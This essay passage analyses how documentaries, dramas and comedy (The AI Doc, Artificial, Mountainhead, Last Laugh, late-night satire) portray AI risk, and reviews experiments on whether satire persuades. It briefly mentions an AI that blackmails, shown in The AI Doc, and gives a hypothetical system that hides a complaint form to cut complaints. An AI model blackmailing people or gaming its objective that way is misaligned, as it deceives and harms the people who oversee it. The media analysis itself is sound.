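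- **Sandwiches.** Leahy says that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI. Weiss-Blatt lists laws that already apply to AI, on matters such as consumer protection, discrimination and privacy. Most of them regulate what companies do with AI, though, and Leahy was talking about its development, so her list only partly answers him.
- **Water.** Hao, a journalist, warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt responds that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. That is a good check on the scale of the problem, though one county can't rule out shortages elsewhere.

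### Soft questions and present harms

Even friendly reviewers noticed how gently Roher treats the company heads. He and Altman congratulate each other on starting families. Altman says OpenAI will make AI safe by releasing it in stages, testing it, and using its lead over competitors. Roher doesn't press him on this, though Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI had a lead over Anthropic even then. Muldowney and Bender take it as a bad sign that the companies' publicity teams reportedly liked the film.

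Mowshowitz defends the approach by arguing that Roher doesn't know enough for a hostile interview and that executives talk more openly when they are at ease. That argument would be more persuasive if the questions had produced something the executives don't say elsewhere. Roher also had a large research team, and someone who had prepared about 140 conversations could have written him three or four difficult questions.

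Critics mostly agree that the film includes AI's present harms, but they disagree about whether it gives them enough time. Silverstein says it doesn't brush aside suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse or the environmental impact of data centres. Tallerico thinks present harms get too little time and wishes Roher had asked who will be able to afford the digital tutors and doctors that the optimists promise. Pulliam-Moore makes a similar complaint about the film's treatment of the badly paid workers who label training data, and finds it odd that a film so full of hand-made art doesn't discuss AI's effect on artists.

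Neither director seems to have answered these criticisms in detail. The closest either came was at the premiere, before most of the reviews appeared, when Roher called the film "really a film about my family". That explains the emphasis on his own fears, but it is a weaker defence of the factual claims, since viewers will remember the blackmailing AI whether or not they care about his family.

### What an apocaloptimist is supposed to do

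The film's publicity, reproduced in Hop Film's *The AI Doc* (2026), defines an apocaloptimist as someone who believes that humanity is "racing towards the worst possible outcome" but still has a chance to avoid it. The definition is very imprecise as a forecast. Someone who thinks disaster is 5% likely if nothing changes might not qualify, but nearly anyone more worried would, up to someone who thinks it 99% likely. The definition is more useful as a description of an attitude, because it rules out both complacency and giving up. Mowshowitz reads the title as describing why Roher wanted to become an apocaloptimist, without claiming that the position is correct.

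Most of the film's reasoning comes from Harris, who argues that if companies release ever more powerful AI without limits, people will misuse it disastrously, and if governments shut it all down, humanity will lose the benefits. The film therefore recommends a narrow path between the two. Mowshowitz is broadly sympathetic but thinks the film doesn't properly justify the claim about disaster, and he wanted more on whether China might agree to limits. The middle position also looks moderate partly because of the extremes the film chose to put on either side.

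After a false ending with hopeful pictures of babies, the film asks viewers to contact Congress and push for international agreement, and shows a QR code that leads to a campaign website. The Center for Humane Technology's page for *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide, a report with seven principles for law and product design, and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. Someone who scans the code because they fear extinction is joining a much broader programme, whose organisers include people from the film.

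In Democracy Now!'s October interview, *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris explained how he thinks public fear could help. Companies and countries race because each is afraid of losing to the others, and he expects this to change once they are more afraid that everyone will lose. Roher said in the same programme, "I'm really scared", and that he struggled to keep what he had learnt separate from the rest of his life. His definition of an apocaloptimist allows for such fear, although the word sounds more cheerful.

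### *Ghost in the Machine*

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, another documentary at the same festival, covers the origins of the pessimists' and optimists' ideas instead of the contest between them. It traces AI back through the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, to the origins of modern statistics and their connection with eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity through selective breeding. It also covers environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

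Both films began with their makers trying out AI generators. Roher tells Altman that his project started when he played with an image generator and was impressed and terrified. Veatch was testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with other artists when she saw it produce racist and sexist material, and OpenAI's lack of interest appalled her further. She followed the footnotes in what she read and interviewed about three dozen experts, including Bender. Muldowney and Bender much prefer her film. They find it better researched, and it is also much closer to Bender's own views.

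*Ghost in the Machine* gives viewers a reason to ask who benefits when people describe AI as unstoppable, which *The AI Doc* largely fails to do. But the history of an idea can't settle whether it is true. Statistics is useful even though eugenicists helped to develop it, and a future AI system could be dangerous even if the people who first predicted it had ugly motives. One review called *Ghost in the Machine* behind the times, and Muldowney and Bender reply that history doesn't expire. They are right about the history, but a judgement that powerful AI is mostly marketing can become outdated quite quickly.

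Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) avoids false balance because it makes little attempt to balance the two camps. Viewers learn one critical perspective in depth but may not hear the case for extinction risk in a form its supporters would recognise. ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc* (2026) recommends watching the two films as a double feature, which seems sensible. Veatch's film is available on PBS's documentary channel on YouTube, among other places.

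### Who saw *The AI Doc*, and did it change their minds?

*The AI Doc* (2026) took $646,020 from 786 cinemas in its opening weekend, according to The Numbers. Takings fell by 61% the following weekend, and the film left cinemas after two weeks with an American total of $1,271,825. At $10 to $13 a ticket, that is about 100,000 to 130,000 people, or roughly one American in 3,000, compared with about one in ten for *The Day After Tomorrow*.

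The people who did see it mostly liked it. Rotten Tomatoes' page for *The AI Doc* (2026) shows that 89% of 53 critics reviewed it favourably and gives an audience score of 87%, although the critics' figure had fallen to 86% by October. These percentages count a lukewarm recommendation the same as an enthusiastic one. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gives the film 65 out of 100. The audience score comes from people who chose to watch a documentary about AI and then to rate it.

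Home viewing began on 14 April, and the film reached Netflix on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, and asked supporters to share it with five people or host a screening. Far fewer people watched it in its first two weeks on Netflix. *The AI Doc* is not among the most-watched English-language films for 14 to 20 September in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026), so it had no more than about 2.2 million views that week. It also missed the following week's list, when tenth place needed about 2.5 million. Even a quarter of that number would be several times its cinema audience.

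Campaigners also used the film in Washington. The Alliance for Secure AI held its *Screening of THE AI DOC* at a Georgetown cinema on the film's opening night, followed by a discussion among people from three advocacy groups. The invitation doesn't describe it as an event for legislators, and there is no clear sign that Congress held a separate screening. In May, The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) used the film as an occasion to argue that Congress should stop being passive about AI.

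Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. There is no published survey of its viewers before and after watching, and no experiment that assigned people to watch it or something else. Pollsters found high levels of public concern in September 2026, but these can't show whether the film changed opinions, because they followed months of news about AI systems breaking into real computer networks. The film's audience was also so small that converting every viewer would barely have changed the results of a national poll.

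## What happens to AI risk when it becomes a drama about OpenAI?

In *Artificial* (2026), Luca Guadagnino's film about OpenAI, the danger of AI comes mainly from the people who run the company, above all Sam Altman, whom Andrew Garfield plays as a charming schemer. This focus makes the risk easier to follow than in *The AI Doc*, where viewers had to judge between strangers' arguments, but it also makes the risk look like a problem that better leadership could remove. Amazon paid for the film, then dropped it less than four months after announcing an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Neon plans to release it in American cinemas on 25 December, so its effect on audiences' beliefs is not yet known.

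### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders, who included Altman, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, said they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone and did not want pressure to make money from it. OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019, but the non-profit's board could still dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and Sutskever changed sides and signed it too. Within five days Altman was back, with a largely new board. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* attributes the firing to a breakdown in communication and trust, which a drama can easily confuse with a dispute about whether OpenAI's systems were safe.

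### The story the film tells

*Artificial* starts in Toronto in 2003. Sutskever (Yura Borisov), aged 17, walks into the office of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance), erases the calculations on Hinton's board and writes his own. The two men later sell their work to Google. *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke, 2026) recounts that a senior executive there can't see how to make money from it. Hinton wants to know that the technology is safe before going further. Sutskever is impatient and feels unappreciated, and Altman and Musk (Ike Barinholtz) persuade him to help found OpenAI.

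Altman then pushes the company to put growth ahead of its ideals. Sutskever is the last to notice, and the plot builds to his attempt to remove Altman, who had believed in him. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, calls Sutskever the "beating heart" of a cold film. Hinton and Mira Murati (Monica Barbaro), OpenAI's chief technology officer, are the voices of reason.

Simon Rich, a former *Saturday Night Live* writer, wrote the script. *NYFF 2026* (Cheshire, 2026) reports that Rich told the premiere's audience he had been concerned about AI since a childhood friend warned him about it. *Why Amazon Ditched Its Prestige Sam Altman Biopic* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Matt Belloni of the newsletter company Puck, who read the script and called it a "straightforward indictment" of a reckless culture, with Altman as a liar and master schemer.

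The film's division between hero and villain is neater than the history. Adams (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, describes Altman getting the whole company to chant "Feel the AGI!" around campfires. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that Sutskever had led staff in that chant at a party. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026), one of the less enthusiastic reviews, complains that the film simplifies everything into black and white and dumbs down even supposedly clever characters to make its message clear.

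### How much of the safety argument reaches the screen

Characters in films about AI seldom disagree about AGI timelines, but here they do. Adams reports that the film's Hinton insists AGI is decades away, while its Sutskever expects it almost immediately. Their timelines match their temperaments, since the professor is patient and the student is eager. Outside the film, many of the people with the shortest timelines are also the most frightened. The real Hinton began warning the public in 2023, after he stopped believing that AI smarter than people was decades away. Someone who knew only the film might see a short timeline as a sign of enthusiasm, when it is one of the main reasons for concern.

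Viewers also see one of AI's makers become afraid of it. ScreenAnarchy describes Sutskever as obsessed first with the beauty of his creation and later with the catastrophe it is likely to cause. The film pays less attention to how a catastrophe would happen. Yorke says it is about AI only as much as *The Social Network* (2010) is about Facebook, "which is to say, not much", and that it shows the race to build a usable model in broad strokes. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* says the science "plays second fiddle to the human drama". Cheshire praises the script's authenticity but admits that its jargon may sometimes overwhelm people.

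Adams jokingly explains AGI to his readers as "the one where the Terminators kill us". The joke suggests that if a film doesn't explain what could go wrong, audiences might fall back on the picture they already have from *The Terminator* (1984).

The film's official synopsis, reproduced by Heath (2026) in *New 'Artificial' trailer*, describes a battle over "who should control the tech that could change the fate of humanity". This takes for granted that somebody can control it. The misalignment argument is that perhaps nobody can, even with excellent intentions. The film is closer to the more common fear in Quinnipiac's poll, that people will use AI to do harm.

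Cheshire writes that the film "doesn't predict anything–neither utopia nor dystopia". But *'Artificial' First Reactions Praise Luca Guadagnino's 'Terrifying' Sam Altman Biopic* (Loving, 2026) quotes one person at the premiere who described it as a comedy about "the absence of responsibility in the face of apocalyptic certainty". Hardly any experts consider an apocalypse certain. People who get no estimate of the risk from a film may take one from its mood, and The A.V. Club compares this film's music to a funeral dirge.

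### The case for blaming people

Cheshire thinks the film makes a strong case that personality, ego and conflicting agendas shape how AI enters the world. The events of 2023 support this. OpenAI's founders had given a board the power to overrule the chief executive for the sake of the mission. When the board tried to use that power, it lost within a week because the staff sided with Altman. A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 wouldn't have helped anyone predict that. Outsiders need to know who can fire whom, and what happens if they try, to judge whether a company will keep its safety promises.

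Personal quarrels, as well as market pressure, did a lot to start the competition between AI companies. Dario Amodei, another character in the film, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Musk started xAI, and Sutskever and Murati each left to found their own companies.

Blame also has a practical use, because members of the public can't do much about the pace of technological change, but they can ask why a particular person released a product before testing was complete. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, praises the film for making clear what drives the people behind OpenAI and how things reached this point.

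Some sceptics of extinction risk would say the film shows the real danger. Bogen sees AI in *Artificial* as an extension of its makers' ambition, without the hesitation and compassion. This is close to Ted Chiang's view that people who fear a ruthless machine are really describing start-up founders. If Chiang is right, a drama about Altman and Musk depicts AI risk more accurately than *The Terminator* does.

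### What a villain leaves out

According to ScreenAnarchy, the film argues that the dangers of AI come from the moral failures of its creators. But misalignment can happen without a moral failure. A company with an honest, kind chief executive could train a system to reduce complaints, then find that the system had hidden the complaint form. A much more capable system could go wrong in the same way under the same executive.

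The film's hero is the man who wanted AGI soonest, and he does as much as anyone to build what he later tries to stop. An attentive viewer could conclude that good intentions are not enough. But the headline of Ryan's review, which ends "And Here's The Guy Who Did It", reflects an easier conclusion, that one man is to blame.

The effect of a better chief executive at one company depends on how many companies are in the race and how close together they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have a 10% chance of releasing a disastrous system in the next ten years, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is about 41%. If one company replaces its chief executive with someone who would never take the risk, that chance falls only to about 34%.

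Now suppose one company is far ahead, with a 30% chance of causing a disaster, while the other four have a 3% chance each. The total is about 38%, and a perfectly careful leader at the front-runner would cut it to about 11%. In this case the personality of one executive is most of the problem. (In reality the chances aren't independent, because a company that slows down may persuade its rivals to do the same or simply hand them its customers.)

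In November 2023, a year after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI looked more like the second case. By June 2026, TheWrap was reporting doubts about whether OpenAI could stay ahead of Google. *Artificial* is therefore probably a better guide to the period it portrays than to the period when people will watch it.

In September 2026, a month before the film's premiere, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, said that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Cheshire mentions this warning to show how timely the film is. But Coxon was talking about executives and senior researchers in general, and had just left Anthropic, which Altman doesn't run.

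A charismatic villain may also leave some viewers thinking that racing to build AGI looks like fun. Ryan compares *Artificial* to *The Wolf of Wall Street* (2013), which some critics thought made its crooked stockbrokers look cool. ScreenAnarchy writes of Garfield's Altman that "you can't help but wish for him to love you", and Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, finds the film exhilarating as well as despairing.

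### Why Amazon gave up the film

Rich's script struggled to find a studio well before Amazon invested in OpenAI. *‘Artificial': Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Struggled to Find a Studio* (Ruimy, 2025) relays Belloni's reporting that Warner Bros. and Paramount turned it down and that some executives found it dull. In June 2025, *Amazon’s MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman* (Morris, 2025) reported that no one had signed a deal yet. Filming ran from the end of July to October, on a budget of about $40 million.

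On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would initially invest $15 billion in OpenAI, and up to $35 billion more if certain conditions were met (The Washington Times, 2026). Those conditions reportedly include OpenAI selling shares to the public or reaching technical milestones (Hajdari, *'Bruising' film about OpenAI picked up by indie studio after Amazon snub*).

On 19 June, Amazon MGM dropped *Artificial*, which was nearly finished and which it had planned to release in early 2027. The studio's statement praised Guadagnino and said the film would be "better served if it were released by a different studio", without saying why. TheWrap reports that the studio denied that the film's subject or tone influenced the decision. Netflix, Focus Features, A24 and the Warner Bros. label Clockwork all passed on the film. Neon bought it around the end of June and gave it its world premiere at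 the New York Film Festival on 5 October.

Amazon's motive is a matter of inference. Bogen states as fact that executives shelved the film because of the company's ties to OpenAI, and an unnamed agent told TheWrap that the investment's influence was "undoubtable". Schwartz makes the economic case. *The Social Network* took more than $224 million at the box office, and the same takings for *Artificial* would be less than half of one percent of the $50 billion investment. Amazon clearly had a financial motive, but that doesn't prove it acted on it. TheWrap's reporters also asked ChatGPT, but its answer isn't further evidence because it only repeated a suspicion already widespread in the press.

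There are other possible explanations. Puck reported that Mike Hopkins, the head of Amazon MGM, made the decision after watching the film, which had turned out darker than the script. Yet Belloni thought the script was already an attack on Altman, so Amazon can't have been very surprised. Doubts about the box office may also have contributed. *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Drew Mixed Reactions Following Secret Buyer Screenings* (Ruimy, 2026) reports that potential buyers were divided, though *Variety* had reported positive reactions at earlier test screenings. Weak prospects would better explain why Netflix didn't want to buy the film than why Amazon, which had already paid for it, didn't want to release it.

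Amazon's investment in OpenAI probably mattered. Amazon accepted a hostile script in 2025 and rejected a hostile film in 2026, and the investment was the biggest known change in between. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the darker tone, because a harsh portrait is more awkward when its subject is a business partner. Welch (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision* that Altman denies any part in the decision and says he "never spoke" to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, about the film. That could well be true even if the investment was the reason, since Amazon's executives didn't need Altman to point out the conflict.

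A24 is also connected to OpenAI through one of its backers, Thrive Capital, which is among OpenAI's largest investors and has a seat on its board. Again, nobody has shown that this affected the studio's choice. On Italian television, Guadagnino blamed a small "tech oligarchy" with radical control over places like the United States.

*Artificial* will come out earlier than Amazon had planned and with far more publicity, so if Amazon wanted to keep the film from the public, it failed. The episode may have more effect on films that haven't been made yet. A manager told TheWrap that people would now think twice before taking projects to Amazon MGM. Ocula's *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?* lists two other films about technology billionaires that seem to have stalled for unknown reasons: Darren Aronofsky's film about Musk, and one by Ben Affleck and Matt Damon about the investor Peter Thiel.

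### The other executives on screen

Several similar films appeared alongside *Artificial* in autumn 2026. Alex Gibney's four-hour documentary *Musk* premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September, according to The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser*. It reached cinemas the week *Artificial* premiered, as did Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, a Sony drama about Facebook. Nathan Fielder made a documentary about Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Yorke adds two films about ruthless men in newspapers and television, and finds the theme tired by now. All these films name real people, unlike *Mountainhead* (2025), whose billionaires are invented.

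The comparison with *The Social Reckoning* shows why AGI is harder to dramatise than social media. Sorkin's film is about Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, who had internal documents about harm that had already happened. No such documents exist for a catastrophe that may happen in 2030. Rich and Guadagnino needed a climax that had already happened, and the best one available was the fight over who should be OpenAI's chief executive.

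A smaller film from January 2026 made Altman stand for AI more literally. *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review* describes how a film-maker who wanted to ask Altman about the ethics of AI couldn't get an interview, so he built a digital copy called Sambot and gradually came to feel responsible for it.

Chow (2026) suggests in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* that the number of films about technology villains could harm the tech industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. Either could happen, but the reactions to *Artificial* so far come from critics, buyers and audiences at festivals and test screenings. The film opens on Christmas Day, and Neon plans a wide North American release on 6 January 2027. It reaches British cinemas on 22 January. Researchers who want to measure its effect should survey people before they see it, because many Americans will already have an opinion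 of Altman from the news.

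## Does comedy help people take AI risk seriously?

Comedy can reach people who would never choose a documentary about AI risk, but jokes don't seem to persuade them any better than plain statements. In experiments on climate change, student debt and Brexit, people took a funny message less seriously than a plain one and worried less about the issue, though their opinions ended up much the same. Comedians also seldom joke about extinction, because chatbots' mistakes and billionaires' vanity are easier material.

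### The clown who shouted "fire"

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard told a story about a fire that starts backstage in a theatre. A clown comes out to warn the audience, who think the warning is part of the show and applaud. When he repeats it, they laugh even harder. Kierkegaard supposed that the world would end like this, with everyone thinking it was a joke. *The first great joke told by AI might be the last one* (Yampolskiy, 2025), an essay on AI and humour, opens with this story.

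The theatre audience's mistake is an extreme case of message discounting, or treating a message as not meant seriously because it came as a joke. In a milder case, someone enjoys a comedian's routine about AI and follows every step of it, but doesn't count it as a reason to change their mind. In a 2007 study of funny messages about social issues, the communication researchers Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne argued that humour makes people like the speaker more and argue back less, but also gives them an excuse to set the message aside.

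Nabi and colleagues also looked for a delayed effect, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. People may forget that a claim came from a comedian sooner than they forget the claim itself, so the claim could become more persuasive over time. They found some evidence of this. If they are right, most studies of satire miss part of its influence, because researchers question people straight after the show.

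One advantage of comedy is that it already has people's attention. Brewer and McKnight point out in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* that many people watch satirical news mainly for entertainment, so they may hear about subjects they would never look up. Jokes may also make a frightening subject bearable for long enough to think about it.

Ridicule can also hurt people who give serious warnings. In the satirical film *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers go on morning television to announce that a comet is about to destroy the Earth. The presenters laugh, and one explains that they "keep the bad news light", as DW recounts. The programme makes the astronomers look like clowns, and AI researchers who worry about comparisons with *The Terminator* fear much the same treatment.

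### A satire about the owners

Jesse Armstrong, the creator of *Succession*, wrote and directed *Mountainhead* (HBO, 2025). Pickard (2025), in *Peak TV*, describes it as the story of four technology billionaires who talk about taking over the world while unrest spreads across it. One of them, Venis, has added AI tools to his social network that let anyone make convincing fake videos, and people in several countries are killing each other over them. His friend Jeff owns an AI that can tell real videos from fakes, but he won't hand it over. The other three decide to murder Jeff and bungle the attempt.

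The AI in *Mountainhead* has no goals of its own. It makes the videos people ask for, and the harm comes from those people and from an owner who won't switch it off. The film is therefore about misuse, and a viewer would learn nothing from it about misalignment. *Artificial* is often funny too, and most of its comedy also comes from the people who run the companies.

Mountainhead comes closest to discussing a timeline in a joke about wishful thinking. Randall, the oldest of the four main characters, has incurable cancer and wants AI to advance quickly enough for him to upload his mind to a computer before he dies. A viewer could fairly conclude that some people predict rapid progress because they need it to happen. That motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

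The film had a fairly large audience. Warner Bros. Discovery reported 1.3 million viewers between its Saturday premiere and the following Wednesday, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Succession’ Creator’s Newest Project Becomes Most-Watched HBO Original Film*. That is at least ten times as many people as saw *The AI Doc* in American cinemas.

### Late-night television

John Oliver devoted the main story of HBO's *Last Week Tonight* to AI in February 2023. He distinguished the narrow systems then in use from general AI, which he said some scientists thought was at least a decade away and others doubted would ever come. Most of the story was about failures such as biased hiring software, and Oliver's main complaint was that AI was stupid in ways people couldn't predict.

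That was a reasonable summary of expert opinion at the time. But the clip is still online, and someone who watches it now will hear a forecast nearly four years old from a presenter they trust. When Oliver returned to AI in June 2025, he covered "slop", the low-quality AI-generated pictures and videos that fill social media, which has little to do with extinction.

According to Brewer and McKnight, John Oliver's *Last Week Tonight* averaged 4.1 million viewers a week across broadcasts, recordings and streaming in its first season, in 2014.

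Jon Stewart of *The Daily Show* is harder to classify. *Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI* (Berger, 2024) quotes him saying on a podcast, "We are aiding and abetting in our own destruction". Berger introduces the quote with a reference to a robot takeover, but Stewart was also worried about how suddenly AI could upend people's lives. "Destruction" could mean mass unemployment or the death of everyone, and a listener can agree with Stewart without knowing which he meant.

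Stewart's interviews make that kind of confusion less likely. In October 2025 he interviewed Tristan Harris on *The Daily Show* and Geoffrey Hinton on his podcast, where Hinton explained how a neural network could learn to recognise a bird. In such interviews the comedian asks the naive questions and makes the jokes, while the guest gives the warning. That might well reduce discounting, because the audience can tell who is being serious. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI as the subject.

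### John Mulaney at Dreamforce

In September 2024, the software company Salesforce hired the stand-up comedian John Mulaney to perform at Dreamforce, its annual conference in San Francisco, which it advertised as the world's largest AI event. Business Insider puts the attendance at about 45,000, and Corporate Event News' *3 Reasons Why Event Profs Should Care About Dreamforce* (2024) reports that the 45-minute set went viral.

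Several of the jokes quoted by Futurism depend on conflicting assumptions about how good AI is. Mulaney told the audience that many of them seemed "imminently replaceable" and asked whether an AI couldn't sit there in a fleece vest just as well, a joke that works only if AI is good enough to do their jobs. But AI has to be rather bad for another joke to work, in which he thanked them for a future where his young son would ask a little cartoon Einstein his questions, get "a sort of good answer" and be passed on to another chatbot.

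Mulaney did joke about human extinction, saying deadpan that if an AI really is smarter than people and says humans should die, then he thinks they should. The joke is about people who would defer to a machine on anything. It comes close to a real concern, that society might gradually hand its decisions to AI, but it doesn't explain why an AI might try to kill people or when one could.

Jokes about the industry may also be fairly harmless when the audience works in it. Salesforce had hired the late-night host Seth Meyers the year before, and he too made fun of the audience. The company presumably wouldn't have paid for such jokes two years in a row if it expected them to turn anyone against AI.

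### *Last Laugh*

The AI Risk Network's *Last Laugh* (2025) is a comedy show whose makers want people to worry about extinction. In each episode, the host, John Sherman, talks to three stand-up comedians under the slogan "Let's laugh while we still can". In the second episode, from August 2025, the show promises "real talk about extinction risk" and asks listeners to contact their elected leaders.

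Even Last Laugh covers easier subjects alongside extinction. The second episode is titled *Will AI Make Sex Boring?*. In *Billion-Dollar Tech Bros & AI Boyfriends*, the comedians discuss huge job offers at technology companies, people who date chatbots, and AI models that behave bizarrely. For the fourth episode, The AI Risk Network lists robot beds, the shape of Roombas, and whether Tom Cruise could save humanity from the machines.

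The comedians in the fourth episode also joke about Elon Musk's estimate of a 10% chance of an apocalypse. Comedy about AI rarely includes a probability, and a listener who remembers this one has learnt something, since one in ten is far too high to ignore. They would still need to know what period it covers and how widely experts' estimates vary. The short film *Writing Doom* draws its comedy more directly from the argument for catastrophe.

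The same episode raises the question of whether comedians will have the last safe jobs. Yampolskiy partly agreed in May 2025, when he wrote that AI still couldn't match a human stand-up and that a truly funny AI might be the missing "fire alarm" for AGI. That alarm would be unreliable and might come too late, because an AI could do most scientific research without ever writing a good joke.

The AI Risk Network gives no audience figures on the show's podcast page. Its subscribers presumably worry about AI already, so the show's best chance of reaching new people is through the comedians, whose followers may know nothing about the subject. Each episode has three different guests, so each could reach a new set of followers.

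### Laughing at failures, makers or dangers

These comedies will probably lead viewers to different conclusions. Jokes about a chatbot's mistakes give viewers reason to think that dangerous AI is a long way off, or that the immediate problem is companies relying on bad software. *Mountainhead* gives them reason to distrust the owners, and perhaps to support regulating them. Only jokes about the danger itself, like those about Musk's 10%, raise the possibility that nobody will be able to control the technology.

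Jokes about AI's failures go out of date fastest. A comedian who gets a laugh from a chatbot's bad arithmetic needs new material once the arithmetic improves, but the audience may go on thinking for years that chatbots are bad at it. Jokes about billionaires are likely to stay funny for longer.

### Does satire change minds?

The best evidence comes from comedy about other topics. *Climate as Comedy* (Brewer and McKnight, 2015) reports an experiment with 424 people in which watching a clip about global warming from either *The Daily Show* or *The Colbert Report* made viewers more certain that it was happening. But Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative pundit, and National Geographic's *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire* (2020) notes that some viewers took him for a real climate change doubter. Mulaney's deadpan remark about letting an AI decide whether humans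 should die could mislead people in the same way.

Brewer and McKnight then tested a four-and-a-half-minute segment of *Last Week Tonight*. In it, Oliver complains that television news creates a false balance by always pitting one climate scientist against one sceptic. He stages a "statistically representative" debate with three sceptics against 97 scientists, and shouts that he can't hear a sceptic "over the weight of scientific evidence". In late 2014, 288 people watched either this segment or one of Oliver's about internet regulation. Afterwards they rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how sure they were that global warming was real and caused by people, and whether they thought most scientists agreed.

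| Average score (1 to 7) | Internet segment | Climate segment |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief, all viewers | 5.64 | 5.97 |
| Belief that scientists agree, all viewers | 5.63 | 6.21 |
| Own belief, least interested viewers | 4.04 | 4.87 |
| Belief that scientists agree, least interested viewers | 4.48 | 5.87 |
| Own belief, most interested viewers | 6.64 | 6.75 |
| Belief that scientists agree, most interested viewers | 6.32 | 6.43 |

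The last four rows, which are estimates from a statistical model, suggest that the segment had the largest effect on people with little interest in the environment, whom comedy is supposed to be good at reaching. For viewers' own beliefs, however, the difference between interested and uninterested people could be due to chance. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

The effect on viewers' own beliefs is less certain than the main results suggest. For those results, Brewer and McKnight excluded fifteen people who got Oliver's opinion wrong after watching the climate segment. They couldn't apply the same check to the other group, who hadn't heard his opinion. With the fifteen people included, the effect on viewers' own beliefs was no longer statistically significant, though the larger effect on what they thought scientists believed remained significant. The sample was also young,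 with a median age of 21, and everyone answered straight after watching.

Both groups watched John Oliver being funny, so the experiment shows that a comic segment can inform people, but not that the comedy helped. Testing that requires comparing a joke with a serious version of the same point. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (Droog and Burgers, 2024) reports six experiments that did this with 3,139 Americans. Participants read a short invented transcript, usually of *The Daily Show*, about climate change, student debt or Brexit. One comic version compared student debt to herpes, because almost everybody has it and it never goes away. A serious version said that many borrowers would still be repaying their loans well into middle age.

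Readers took the message a little less seriously when it was funny. In the climate experiment, the serious version scored 2.19 on a seven-point scale of how much readers discounted the message, while the two funny versions scored 3.06 and 3.22. Every funny version in the three experiments that measured discounting averaged below 4, the middle of the scale, so most readers could tell that the host meant it.

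The jokes also left people less angry and less worried. On climate change, worry averaged 4.13 out of 7 after the serious version, and 3.30 and 3.70 after the two funny ones. Yet in every experiment, people rated the problems about equally serious whether they saw a funny or a serious version. Droog and Burgers think that opposite effects cancelled out, because people who found a message funny agreed with it more, while people who discounted it or felt less worried agreed with it less. That may be right, but they measured amusement, worry and opinions at about the same time, so the influence could run the other way. For example, someone who already cared about student debt might find a joke about it funnier.

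If joking makes people less worried, then using it to make a frightening subject bearable has a drawback. Someone who avoids thinking about AI because it terrifies them might think about it more clearly after a laugh, but someone who has never thought about it may conclude that it isn't urgent. The second case may be less common than it used to be, since most Americans already worry about AI.

Wider research has found similar results. Burgers and Brugman's *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022) combines 70 results from studies with 22,969 participants. People learnt more from satire than from an irrelevant message or none at all, but no more than from ordinary news, and there was only limited evidence that satire persuaded them. The effects were stronger for television than for print or online satire, and when the target was a person or group. Given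 these findings, *Mountainhead* may have a better chance of turning viewers against technology billionaires than *Last Laugh* has of convincing them that AI could kill everyone.

### *Don't Look Up*

Adam McKay made *Don't Look Up* as a parable about climate change. In the film, astronomers find a comet that has a 99.78% chance of hitting Earth, and they know it would hit in a little over six months. In a good joke about how politicians handle forecasts, the president is relieved to hear that the chance isn't 100% and suggests calling it 70%. In *Time* in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared the world's response to AI with the response to the comet.

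Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, report that people streamed 150 million hours of *Don't Look Up* in a single week, enough for about 65 million complete viewings. Very few satires have had an audience of that size. Marshall and Lu also found that the film's effect depended on politics. In a national survey with over 2,700 responses, support for immediate government action on the climate was 1% higher among Democrats who had watched the film and 9% higher among independents, but 15% lower among Republicans.

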